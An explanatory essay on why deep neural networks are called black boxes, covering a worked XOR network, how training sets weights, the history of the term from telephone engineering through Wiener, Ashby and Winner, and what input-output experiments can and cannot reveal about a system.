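# Why deep neural networks are black boxes and cameras are not

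## What is a black box, and what is a neural network?

A black box is a system that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. Engineers have long used the term, but it now comes up most often in discussions of deep neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. A neural network takes in numbers that encode something such as a photograph or a sentence, does a great many simple calculations with them, and puts out other numbers, which ordinary software turns into a label or a word. "Deep" means that the calculations come in many layers, each working on the results of the one before.

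To most people, a camera is a black box too. They press a button and get a picture, but few could say how the lens, sensor and processor produced it, just as few chatbot users could explain a neural network. The engineers who build a camera, however, know what each part does and why it is there. Those who build a large neural network can print out every number inside it and still cannot say, in general, why it gave one answer and not another.

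### Four reasons why a box may be black

People call a box black for different reasons. Sometimes they choose to ignore the inside, which is called black-boxing. A programmer who wants to know whether software adds up invoices correctly can feed it some invoices and check the totals without reading the code. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe this as a deliberate method in which a scientist treats a model as a black box to leave out details that don't matter for the purpose at hand. A box can be black in this sense whether or not anyone understands the inside. This sense is the closest to the definition that the political theorist Langdon Winner gave.

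The other reasons apply when a person wants to look inside but can't see or understand what is there. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three sources of opacity in programs that filter spam, flag credit card fraud and score loan applicants. Burrell calls a program opaque when the people who receive its result cannot tell how the program reached it. The first source is secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code even when it is public. The third comes from how machine learning programs work and the scale at which they run, and it prevents even a skilled reader with full access from understanding the result.

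These kinds of black box are worth distinguishing because each has a different remedy. Someone who ignores the inside of a system can start examining it, a court or regulator can force a company to disclose how its system works, and a programming course can help someone who can't read code. None of these helps with a system that nobody understands. If that problem has a remedy, it is research. People often cite COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, as a black box, and for the defendant it is one. But Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, point out that it is opaque because of its owner's property rights, and that its documentation suggests it isn't too complicated to follow.

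*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a system is always opaque to somebody. Müller gives the example of a bank that rejects a credit card application and tells the customer only that "the system has decided". The customer doesn't know the reasons, even if the bank could look them up. Müller calls this shallow opacity. In other cases, the analysts who run the system don't know the reasons either. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases where they could not find out even with their best efforts.

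Müller starts from an older definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Including time is useful because a process that is opaque this year may not be opaque next year. Requiring knowledge of all the relevant elements is more awkward, because a lens designer may know very little about the circuits on the sensor. If those circuits count as relevant, a camera is opaque to each of the people who make it. For the comparison with neural networks, it matters more whether anybody has the missing knowledge. With a camera, the lens designer can ask a colleague who does.

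### A network small enough to read

A neural network is easiest to grasp with a pencil in hand. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook, give one that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. Its job is to put out 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and to put out 0 otherwise. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR; in plain words it is "one or the other but not both". The entire network fits on three lines:

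h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Here "max(0, …)" means: keep the number if it is positive, and otherwise write 0. Suppose both inputs are 1. Then h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2·1, which is 0, as it should be. The four possible inputs give:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
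| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In this network, h1 and h2 are neurons, or "units" in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024). A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, in this case max(0, …). The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Together, h1 and h2 form one layer, and the output forms another.

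In this example, both inputs go into h1 and h2 with weights of 1, and h1 and h2 go into the output with weights of 1 and −2. The biases of h1, h2 and the output are 0, −1 and 0. Jurafsky and Martin draw a bias as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1, so by their count the network has nine weights. These weights stay fixed while the activations depend on the input.

The network needs a middle layer because a single weighted sum cannot produce the required outputs. When x1 is 0, the output has to rise as x2 goes from 0 to 1, and when x1 is 1, it has to fall. A weighted sum has only one fixed weight for x2, so it cannot do both. Goodfellow and his co-authors calculate that the weighted sum with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input. Adding more layers of weighted sums doesn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A second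 layer helps only because max(0, …) puts a kink in the line.

From the three lines, a reader can also explain *how* the network does this. h1 counts how many inputs are on. h2 stays at 0 until both are on. The output is the count, minus two when both are on. This explanation allows predictions that the table alone does not. Changing the −2 to −1 should make the network subtract only one, which turns "one or the other but not both" into "one or the other, or both", and the last row does then give 1. If the inputs are 3 and 0, which it wasn't designed for, the network will output 3 − 4, or −1. Engineers use the term "white box" both for a system whose inside is open to view and for one that somebody built to a known plan, and this network fits both meanings.

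### How training sets the weights

Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote those nine weights down. But nobody knows what the weights should be for a network that recognises faces or continues a sentence, so engineers find them with a procedure called training.

Training begins with small random numbers for the weights. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and boils the difference down to a single number, the error (the textbooks say "loss"). It then works out, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. An algorithm called backpropagation gets all these rates in one sweep, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Then each weight takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the error:

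new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the error changes with that weight)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers pick. Then comes the next example, and so on, a great many times over.

The small network shows what one such correction looks like. Say the weight from h2 to the output stands at −1.5 when it should be −2, and everything else is right. Three of the four inputs still give the correct answer, but 1 and 1 now gives 2 − 1.5, which is 0.5 instead of 0. If the error is the square of the miss, it comes to 0.25, and the rate for this weight is twice the miss times the activation of h2, or 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. With η at 0.1, the weight moves from −1.5 to −1.6 and the miss shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. The next step brings it to 0.32, and after ten steps it is down to about 0.05. (Real training would adjust all nine weights at every step. Holding the other eight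 still keeps the sum short.)

This procedure never uses the idea of counting the inputs or checking whether both are on. The examples specify the output but not what h1 and h2 should do, which is the reason Goodfellow and his co-authors give for the name "hidden layer". They also warn that many different sets of weights compute the same function, and that training, whose result depends on where it starts, would usually not find whole-number weights as tidy as the ones they chose for their example. So even a network this small, once trained, may well give the right answers using a handful of untidy decimals that take some effort to interpret.

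The same procedure produces the networks that generate text. In the simple version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the network receives the last few words, each as a list of numbers, and outputs the probability of each word in its vocabulary coming next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of about 4.6. Nobody has to write out the right answers, because any existing text already contains them.

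### Seeing every number

A current network differs from the pencil-and-paper one mainly in size. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion at a time, because each piece of text passes through only part of the network. A person reading all the weights at one per second, without stopping, would need nearly 90,000 years. The model's predecessor has the same number of weights, in 93 layers, according to the specifications in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Other large Chinese models are somewhat smaller. Shepparton News put DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 trillion weights each.

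A published model like this makes a good test because anyone with enough storage can have all its weights, so secrecy can't be what makes it opaque. Lack of expertise can't be the reason either, because even people who have spent their careers on neural networks cannot tell from the weights why the model answers as it does.

Thomas Fel, who studies image-recognition models and was until recently a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, dislikes the phrase "black box" for this reason. In the Harvard Gazette's *A beautiful puzzle*, he says he thinks of such a model "more as a glass box", with all the weights and numbers in plain sight: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The "yet" expresses a hope that results may or may not justify, but he is right that we can see inside. Some engineers use "glass box" as another name for a white box, and a model with published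 weights is a white box in the sense that its inside is open to view. It is not a white box in the sense of being built to a known plan, because engineers planned the layers and the training procedure but not what the individual weights would do.

Two terms, which Doboszewski and Elder credit to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, describe more exactly what the experts are missing. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its weights. Both definitions assume experts who can inspect the network, so neither secrecy nor a lack of expertise can make a network opaque in these senses. The XOR network with its nine hand-picked weights is not inference-opaque, and training-opacity doesn't apply to it because nobody trained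 it.

Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, who argue that humans cannot follow a deep network's computations within a reasonable time, either during training or when it turns an input into an output. This is true, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are black boxes. A digital camera's processor also does far more calculations for a single picture than anyone could check by hand, yet the engineers who programmed it can still say what those calculations are for.

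## Where did the idea of the black box come from, and what did Langdon Winner say about it?

The idea of the black box is older than the name and comes from telephone engineering. People connecting pieces of equipment needed to know what each piece did to a signal, but could usually wait to learn how it did so.

### Circuits known by their terminals

In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described circuits by their terminals alone. He worked with what engineers now call a two-port, a circuit with one pair of terminals where a signal goes in and another pair where it comes out. At each pair, an engineer can measure a voltage and a current. For a circuit of ordinary coils, capacitors and resistors, two equations tie the four measurements together. In modern notation:

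V1 = a·I1 + b·I2

V2 = c·I1 + d·I2

V1 and I1 are the voltage and current at the first pair of terminals, and V2 and I2 are those at the second. The four numbers a, b, c and d describe the circuit, whether it has three parts or three hundred, and they are all that the equipment on either side can detect of it. They change with the frequency of the signal, so a full description gives all four at every frequency.

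The term "black box" probably came after Breisig's work, although some later writers use it to describe his idea and date the term to his work as well. In *Building the Black Box*, a history of how scientists adopted the idea from electronic engineers, Petrick (2020) writes that it began as "an unnamed concept involving inputs and outputs".

The next step was to work backwards, from the behaviour to the circuit. Engineers call this synthesis, and Belevitch (1962), in *Summary of the History of Circuit Theory*, dates its beginnings to 1926–1935. The German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer submitted a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1926. Until then, according to *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000), whose first author is his son, engineers typically took a particular circuit and worked out what it did. Cauer started from the response that an engineer wanted at each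 frequency and asked which circuits would produce it. He wanted to know which responses a circuit can have, how to approximate a desired response with one that a circuit can have, and which circuits are equivalent, meaning that they behave alike from outside.

Two simple circuits show what equivalence means. In the first, three 1-ohm resistors meet at a common centre, like a star, and their free outer ends serve as terminals. Current between any two terminals passes through two resistors, so an engineer measures 2 ohms. In the second, three 3-ohm resistors form a triangle with a terminal at each corner. Current between any two corners splits between a direct route of 3 ohms and a longer route of 6 ohms, which in parallel also give 2 ohms. If one of these circuits is sealed in a box, no electrical measurement at the terminals will reveal which one it is.

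For Cauer this was good news, because the engineer could choose whichever version was cheapest to make. Cauer and colleagues, writing about his work, call the thing he wanted to fill a "black-box", but the term is theirs, not his, and they put it in inverted commas. The engineer knows what the circuit must do and hasn't yet decided how it will do it, so nothing inside is hidden from anyone.

### Radar sets and enemy pilots

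The name "black box" seems to come from wartime radar. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traces its popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which kept its amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. The name may therefore have first described the color of the boxes. In a later conversation with Najafi, *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison*, Galison said that calling a circuit a black box meant that it performed in a certain way and that its user didn't have to understand the layout.

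The physicists who joined the radar projects were slow to accept this. According to *Pragmatism at War* (Galison, 2001), they were proud of their command of electricity and magnetism and expected to solve each problem completely. But radar waves were so short that ordinary wires and capacitors acted as antennas, and the engineers had to build their components out of hollow copper in peculiar shapes. Calculating the fields inside even one of these was far harder than anything the physicists had done before, and by the time they understood one shape, the engineers would have introduced two others.

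Radio engineers already had a way around this. On paper, they replaced a loudspeaker with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation between input and output, so they could design the rest of the radio without calculating how the loudspeaker's cardboard vibrates. Physicists on both the American and Japanese sides learned to treat their copper volumes the same way. After the war, Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichiro Tomonaga used this approach in particle physics, where they described particles at some distance from a collision and left out the details of the collision itself.

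The physicists could have worked out the fields in any piece of copper, using equations that were about seventy years old, but they ignored the inside to save time. For the mathematician Norbert Wiener, also at MIT, the black box was a German bomber and its pilot, and he had no way to examine the inside.

Wiener was trying to build a machine that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where to aim. A shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach a plane, and a pilot who expected shells did not fly straight. Wiener's predictor took radar measurements of a plane over several tens of seconds, worked out the statistics of its movements and projected them forward. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it did not matter to Wiener whether the pilot, the wing design or the wind was the cause. Data from one pilot was little use for predicting another, so the machine started afresh with each.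 Officials who saw the machine found its predictions uncanny, but it never worked for more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was too short to help a gunner.

In a letter of June 1942, which Galison quotes, Wiener connected this project with the older engineering tradition. He described his approach as part of communication engineering, in which the function of an instrument is "specified before anyone takes up the actual constitution of the apparatus in the box". Cauer worked in the same order, which suits someone designing a device. It is less suited to studying an enemy pilot, who was not designed to a specification and whose existing inner workings Wiener could not examine.

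Wiener soon applied the same treatment to the gunner on his own side, even though he could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring approached him about reducing mental abilities to inputs and outputs, and sent a list of fourteen to start with. Boring pictured the brain as a mysterious box with knobs on it. By the end of the war, people were using the same picture for an amplifier that any technician could open and for a brain that nobody understood, which has caused confusion ever since.

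### Ashby's bicycle

The term entered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in the early 1950s. Petrick found one of its first appearances in the journal of W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist. Ashby noted that Wiener talked about "the problem of the black box" when he visited the Burden Neurological Institute in January 1951. The problem was to take a box with unknown contents, feed it inputs, watch the outputs, and deduce a machine that would behave the same way.

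Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black box, and set out a method for studying one by varying its inputs and recording the results. In the preface, he refers to "the so-called Black Box theory", which deals with systems that an observer can't inspect completely. He clearly had the brain in mind, since he was director of research at a mental hospital and hoped the book would help doctors restore sick patients to health.

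In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby then extends the idea to everyday things, arguing that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes" and that people have been working with black boxes all their lives. He writes that people tend to think a bicycle is not a black box because they can see every link between the pedals and the wheel, although they can't see the force holding the metal's atoms together, which is what ultimately connects the two. A child learns to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals makes the wheels turn. Ashby adds that an observer who has studied a set of black boxes can connect them to build a machine, as engineers do with real parts.

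Ashby is right about the atoms, but if nobody can call a bicycle open until they have seen the forces between its atoms, then nothing is open, and the term no longer distinguishes a camera from a neural network. A few pages earlier in the same chapter, he says more usefully that an engineer designing a bridge ignores the atoms and treats the girders as units, which the nature of girders happens to permit. An engineer can state in a line or two how a girder bends under a load, whatever its atoms are doing, and the same is true of a bicycle chain. Every system has something unseen at the bottom, so it is more interesting to ask whether it also has medium-sized parts, like girders, that a person can describe and then rely on.

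Ashby also shows that an observer who knows completely how each box behaves, and how the boxes are connected, can predict the behaviour of the whole. No new properties can emerge. This holds for any neural network with published weights, because each neuron does a small, simple sum and the file of weights gives every connection. One can therefore predict the output by running the network. But Ashby's result does not guarantee a description like "h1 counts how many inputs are on", which is what made the XOR network intelligible.

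Some writers who accept Ashby's claim have gone further. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, holds that every black box may contain further black boxes, and that nobody ever "whitens" one, because behaviour that has been consistent so far may not stay consistent. That last point is an old worry about all knowledge drawn from experience, including our expectation that the sun will rise. It gives no reason to think that people understand a bicycle as badly as they understand a brain.

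### Wiener's white boxes

In 1961, Wiener defined the black box and its opposite, the white box, in a footnote to the preface of the second edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948). He admitted that the terms were convenient expressions "of not very well determined usage". He used "black box" for a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past inputs, but "for which we do not necessarily have any information of the structure". A white box is apparatus that somebody has built to a definite plan to produce a relation between input and output that they chose beforehand.

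The words "not necessarily" let the term cover both the amplifier and the pilot. The opposite of a black box is a planned box, though one might have expected a transparent one. Opening a black box would have shown Wiener its parts but not the plan.

Wiener used the terms "black box" and "white box" to describe a way to copy an unknown circuit. He proposed feeding the same random electrical noise into both boxes, multiplying their outputs together from moment to moment, and taking the average. This average measures how much of the white box's behavior is present in the black box's.

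Suppose, for simplicity, that the boxes have no memory, that the noise x is distributed symmetrically about 0, and that x² averages 1. The black box triples its input, but the engineer doesn't know this. One white box passes its input on unchanged, so the product of its output and the black box's is 3x², which averages 3. Another white box computes x² − 1. The product of its output and the black box's is 3x³ − 3x, which averages 0 because the positive and negative values cancel. The engineer now knows to use three times the first white box's output and none of the second's. With enough white boxes of different kinds, the same procedure can copy much more complicated circuits. Wiener notes that feedback can even set the white boxes' levels automatically, and that the finished copy will do what the black box does "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

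This is much like training a neural network, since in both cases a machine adjusts its own numbers by comparing its output with a target, and Wiener does call such processes learning. Yet he still regards the copy as a white box, with some reason, because he decided what each component computes before he started. The adjustment only determines how much each component contributes to the total, so the 3 in the example means something by itself. In a deep network, training also has to determine what the hidden neurons compute.

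### Sociologists open the box

In the 1980s sociologists and historians took up the term to complain that too many of their colleagues wrote about the effects of technology without examining where it came from. In their essay "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts", Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker urged scholars to open the black box and study how people had come to build a machine in one way and not another.

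Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s was fast and dangerous. Athletic young men liked it for that, while many women and older riders saw only a machine that would throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that different groups wanted different things from a bicycle, and that the modern design won when enough of them could accept it, not because it was plainly better. Inside their black box, they were looking for people and the disputes that had been forgotten once the design seemed obvious, rather than Ashby's metal or a mechanic's chain and gears.

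In 1987 the French sociologist Bruno Latour used "black box" for an instrument or a fact that scientists no longer question. In *Pandora's Hope*, twelve years later, he defined blackboxing as "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". In his account, the forgetting happens because people stop asking about the inside of anything that works reliably, so people outside the trade know less about a machine the better it works.

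Meters for electric current and voltage are a good example. Instrument makers have sold them since the second half of the nineteenth century, and a user only has to connect one to a circuit and read the number. Connelly and Chang, in *Galvanometers and the Many Lives of Scientific Instruments*, think that a clear majority of today's users don't know the theory or the design in detail. But anyone who wants to learn them still can, as Connelly and Chang did.

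Latour's account fits a camera very well but a neural network only in part. Engineers argued openly about how many layers to use and how to train them, and most chatbot users have never heard of those arguments. But success cannot have hidden how the weights work, because engineers never understood that in the first place.

### Winner's empty box

Langdon Winner thought the sociologists had opened the black box but missed what mattered. *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (Winner, 1993), published in *Science, Technology, and Human Values*, began as a presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite it for its definition of a black box as a device or system that "for convenience, is described solely in terms of its inputs and outputs".

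Winner presents this definition as the usual meaning of the term in both technical and social science, which it had been for decades by 1993. He needed it to explain his title, and the article then moves on to another subject.

People who quote Winner's definition for neural networks generally skip the words "for convenience", which make the black box a matter of how someone chooses to describe a thing. A person who leaves the inside of a camera out of a description for convenience could include it later. Nothing in Winner's definition suggests that the inside is beyond anyone's understanding, and his argument would make no sense if it were, since his complaint is about what scholars reported after they had looked.

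Winner credited the social constructivists with studying real cases closely and showing that the line between the social and the technical is much less sharp than it seems. But he asked readers to notice "what one gives up as well as what one gains" by working this way, and he thought one gives up a great deal.

Winner first objected that the constructivists (as he called Pinch, Bijker, Latour and their allies) explained where a technology came from but said little about what it did to people once it was in use. They also built their histories around the "relevant" social groups, which in practice tended to mean those with a part in the decision. Winner asked about the people who had no say in it but had to live with the result, whom a historian would miss by following only the participants.

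This second charge is not wholly fair to Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle. They counted women among their relevant groups, even though the makers of the high-wheeled bicycle had hardly thought of them, and they also counted people who hated bicycles. They could include these people because they had left a record of what they thought, so Winner's point still holds for anyone who left no record.

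Winner also thought the constructivists overlooked larger social forces. Older critics of technology such as Karl Marx, Lewis Mumford and Martin Heidegger had looked for patterns that run through a whole society, such as the division between those who own machines and those who work them. A scholar who asks each group of actors in turn what it wanted may never find such a pattern. Winner's main objection was that the constructivists, as a matter of method, would not judge whether a technology was good or bad for people. He thought that this was itself a political position, and one that left existing injustices unchallenged.

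Winner agreed that the sociologists had found a colourful range of people and processes inside the box. He still called it "a remarkably hollow one" because nobody who had looked inside had anything to say about how people ought to live with machines. "Empty" does not mean that the box had no mechanism or that the mechanism was too hard to follow.

The article ends with a dispute about bridges. In an earlier essay, Winner had argued that Robert Moses, who built much of twentieth-century New York, made the bridges over certain Long Island roads too low for buses, and so kept poor and Black people away from the beaches. The sociologist Steve Woolgar disagreed that the bridges themselves were political, and saw their politics as part of one interpretation among several. Winner treated this as an example of what was wrong with Woolgar's approach, because if every account of a bridge is just another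 interpretation, a scholar has no firm ground from which to object to it. Woolgar had a point, since a low bridge doesn't prove what its builder intended. But Winner's argument about consequences doesn't depend on intent, because a bus that is too tall for a bridge can't pass under it, however the bridge is interpreted.

Within a year, Mark Elam answered for the constructivists in the same journal, with a comment whose title was about laying Winner's fears to rest, and Winner wrote a reply. They disagreed about politics and method, but neither doubted that one could open a machine and see how it worked.

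### Ignoring a box and failing to understand it

The philosopher Helen Meskhidze separated the two meanings in a 2023 paper on machine learning in cosmology. The first is a black box as an object, whose insides an investigator cannot see and is trying to learn about. The second is what she calls the method of ignoration, in which an investigator who already knows what matters leaves out the rest on purpose. Doboszewski and Elder take the idea of black-boxing as a deliberate method from her.

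The name comes from nineteenth-century physics. William Thomson and Peter Tait mentioned the method in a treatise on mechanics, and James Clerk Maxwell explained it in 1879. Some systems have quantities whose values make no difference to anything else. One example is a perfectly even flywheel spinning inside a sealed case. Its speed matters, because a fast wheel makes the case hard to tilt, but it doesn't matter which point on the rim is at the top at a given moment. No observation of the case could reveal which point that is, and Maxwell concluded that the only scientific course was to ignore such quantities.

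Meskhidze's own example is less clear-cut. Cosmologists test theories by simulating how matter in the universe clumps together under gravity. Some of these simulations follow more than 16 million particles, and covering every combination of settings would take far more runs than cosmologists can practically do. So they run the simulation for a limited number of settings and train a program, in one case a neural network, to fill in the results for the others. Some of them worry that they are giving up understanding for speed. Meskhidze thinks they aren't, because they still have the simulation, which contains what they understand about gravity and matter. The network only lets them leave out the simulation's details while they look at how the results vary with the settings.

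This seems right about the universe, but the network is still a black box, because nobody has explained how it fills in the gaps. The cosmologists can accept that because, if a result looks odd, they can run the full simulation at that setting and compare. The philosopher Michael Strevens, on whom Meskhidze draws, gives two good reasons for ignoring how something works. Either the details make no difference to the question, or they are another specialist's job. The second reason applies to nearly everyone who uses a camera and most of the people who make one. Chatbot users may rely on it too, assuming that the engineers who trained the model can explain how it reached its answer, but the engineers don't have that explanation either.

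## What can be learned about a system from its inputs and outputs alone?

People who can't look inside a system, or have decided not to, can still experiment on it. Experiments often work well for predicting what the system will do in conditions like those already tried. They work much less well for finding out what is inside, and there are proofs of how much they can't reveal.

### Ashby's record

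In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby mentions a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had developed a fault. Somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. He then imagines a harder case, a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter pushes a switch and the box's hum rises in pitch, then presses a button by accident and the box warms up by 20 degrees. The experimenter can only write down each action and what followed it, a record Ashby calls the protocol.

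Collecting it takes no skill at first. Someone who knows nothing about the box might as well throw dice to decide what to press next. The work comes afterwards. In Ashby's example, the box has a control with two positions, α and β, and a dial that can show f, g, h or j. After 17 observations, the experimenter finds every moment when the dial showed f and the control was at α, notes what the dial showed next, and does the same for the other combinations:

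| Dial now | Next, with control at α | Next, with control at β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | never observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

Whenever a combination came up more than once, the same reading followed it, so the experimenter can use the table to predict what the box will do. But the dial showed g only once, at the very beginning, and nothing in the table leads back to it, so the experimenter can't find out what β would have done then. Ashby compares this to investigating a new type of enemy mine, which explodes and can't be tried again.

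He concludes that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, everything one can learn from a black box comes from rearranging the protocol: "all that, and nothing more". The choice of what to record matters a good deal, as his example of a 40-centimetre pendulum shows. When released at 30 degrees, it passes 10 degrees after a quarter of a second and is at 24 degrees on the other side a quarter of a second later. When released at 10 degrees, it has only got to 3 degrees after a quarter of a second. The angle alone doesn't determine where the pendulum will be next, so the experimenter also needs to record how fast it is moving.

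### Three boxes that measure 100 ohms

Suppose a sealed box has two terminals, and a meter across them reads 100 ohms. The box may hold a single 100-ohm resistor, two 50-ohm resistors in series, or two 200-ohm resistors in parallel. These circuits are equivalent at the terminals. At 5 volts, for example, each lets through 0.05 amps.

A destructive test would narrow down the possibilities. If the experimenter raises the voltage until a resistor burns through, the box with two resistors in parallel will still conduct, and the meter will read 200 ohms. The other two boxes will stop conducting. So a wider range of inputs can distinguish boxes that a narrower range can't, though in this case it ruins the box and still doesn't tell one resistor from two in series.

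Ashby reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that an unlimited number of relay circuits can produce any given behaviour. Relays are switches that an electric current opens and closes. For example, a circuit that conducts only when relays X and Y are both on can be built with one contact from each relay, wired in series. Adding more contacts from X to the series doesn't change when the circuit conducts, so there is no limit to the number of circuits that behave this way.

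Ashby has a stranger pair of his own. One is a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid and is turned through a spring. The other is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If the parts have the right values, the dials on the two machines will agree for any sequence of inputs, because both obey the same equation:

a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w

In this equation, w is the input, z is the output, z′ is the output's rate of change, and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. An engineer can predict how the wheel will move by building the circuit or by solving the equation. If the middle of each machine were covered, no test at the dials would show which one was the wheel.

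### Moore's machine

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore asked how much an experimenter could work out about a machine that steps from one internal state to another. One of his examples, which Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, go through, has only four states. Its output can be a lamp that lights in state 4, and its inputs can be two buttons, A and B:

| State | Lamp | A leads to | B leads to |
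|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off, and an experimenter who has this whole table wants to know whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If they press A, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and nothing they do later can reveal which of the two the machine started in. If they press B, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3 and can't be told apart either. Since these are the only two buttons, no sequence of presses is guaranteed to identify the starting state.

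With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press A on one and B on the other and get the answer. Calude and Calude point out that opening the case would also work. Neural networks are unusually convenient for experiments with copies, since anyone who has the weights can copy the network and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

Moore also proved that for any machine and any set of experiments on it, even with copies to test, other machines would have given exactly the same results, and some further experiment would tell them apart from it. Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains that however many states an experimenter has seen, the machine may have more. For example, a lamp that has gone on and off with alternate presses of a switch for a thousand presses may be an ordinary lamp, or it may contain a counter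 that cuts the power at press 1,001.

The lamp is a more worrying case than the resistors. The three 100-ohm boxes keep behaving alike in ordinary use, so their owner loses nothing by not knowing what is inside, but the lamp may do something its owner doesn't expect. Fields does not think this should stop anyone from building and using models of a system. It only means that experiments can't show that a model is complete.

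The philosopher Mario Bunge, who published a general theory of black boxes in 1963, distinguished three problems. Prediction is finding the output, given the input and how the system behaves. Inverse prediction is finding the input, given the output and how the system behaves. Explanation is finding what kind of system could have produced a list of inputs and outputs, given only that list.

Predicting a system's output from its input is easier than inferring the input from the output, and inferring the mechanism from both is harder still. In an XOR network with nine weights, inputs of 0 and 1 always give an output of 1, but an output of 1 could have come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0. Even a complete list of the four input pairs and their outputs doesn't determine what is in the box, which could be this network, a network with quite different weights, or a clerk who looks up each answer on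 a card.

### Testers, modellers and oracles

A programmer who checks invoice totals without reading the code is doing black-box testing. The tester compares a program's outputs with a specification, a statement of what the program must do. If a shop's program must take 10 per cent off orders of 100 euros or more, the tester will try 99.99, 100 and 100.01, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. Not reading the code can help, because a tester who has read it may adopt the programmer's misunderstanding of the specification.

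A tester who sees only inputs and outputs will probably miss a stray instruction that cancels a discount on 29 February, which a reader of the code would notice. Testers can seldom try every input. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

Engineers who practise system identification have no specification to check against. They start with a system that already exists, such as a building or a chemical plant, and use a record of its inputs and outputs to make a model that predicts it. If they also build in what they know of the physics, they call the result a grey-box model. For a heated room they might write:

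temperature in an hour = temperature now + a × heater power − b × (temperature now − outside temperature)

We can then calculate a and b from the record. If the room cools from 20 degrees to 19 with the heater off and 10 degrees outside, b is 0.1. If it warms from 20 to 22 in the same weather with a 2-kilowatt heater on, a is 1.5. Both numbers have physical meanings, so an engineer who insulates the walls will know that b should go down. A neural network trained on the same record might predict the temperature just as well, but it would be a black-box model, and we couldn't expect any single weight to represent the walls' insulation.

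Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem takes, uses an imaginary black box called an oracle. An algorithm can ask the oracle questions and gets each answer in a single step, but it cannot look inside. Suppose an oracle answers yes to exactly one whole number between 1 and a million. An algorithm may need 999,999 questions to be sure which number it is, although a single line of the oracle's code might reveal it if there were code to read. Because the algorithm can use only the answers, theorists can prove how many questions a problem needs. Such proofs are much harder to find for algorithms that can examine the inside of the box.

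### The network that followed the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to drive. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he would steer a Humvee for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera's pictures and his movements, and then let it take over. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

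*Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes a tiny network with 30 × 32 inputs, five hidden neurons and 30 outputs for the direction of travel, which makes 4,950 connections. Pomerleau could look up the weight of every connection, but he found out why the network failed at a bridge by showing it many different pictures and seeing how it responded. It had been using the grass at the side of the road to tell which way the road went.

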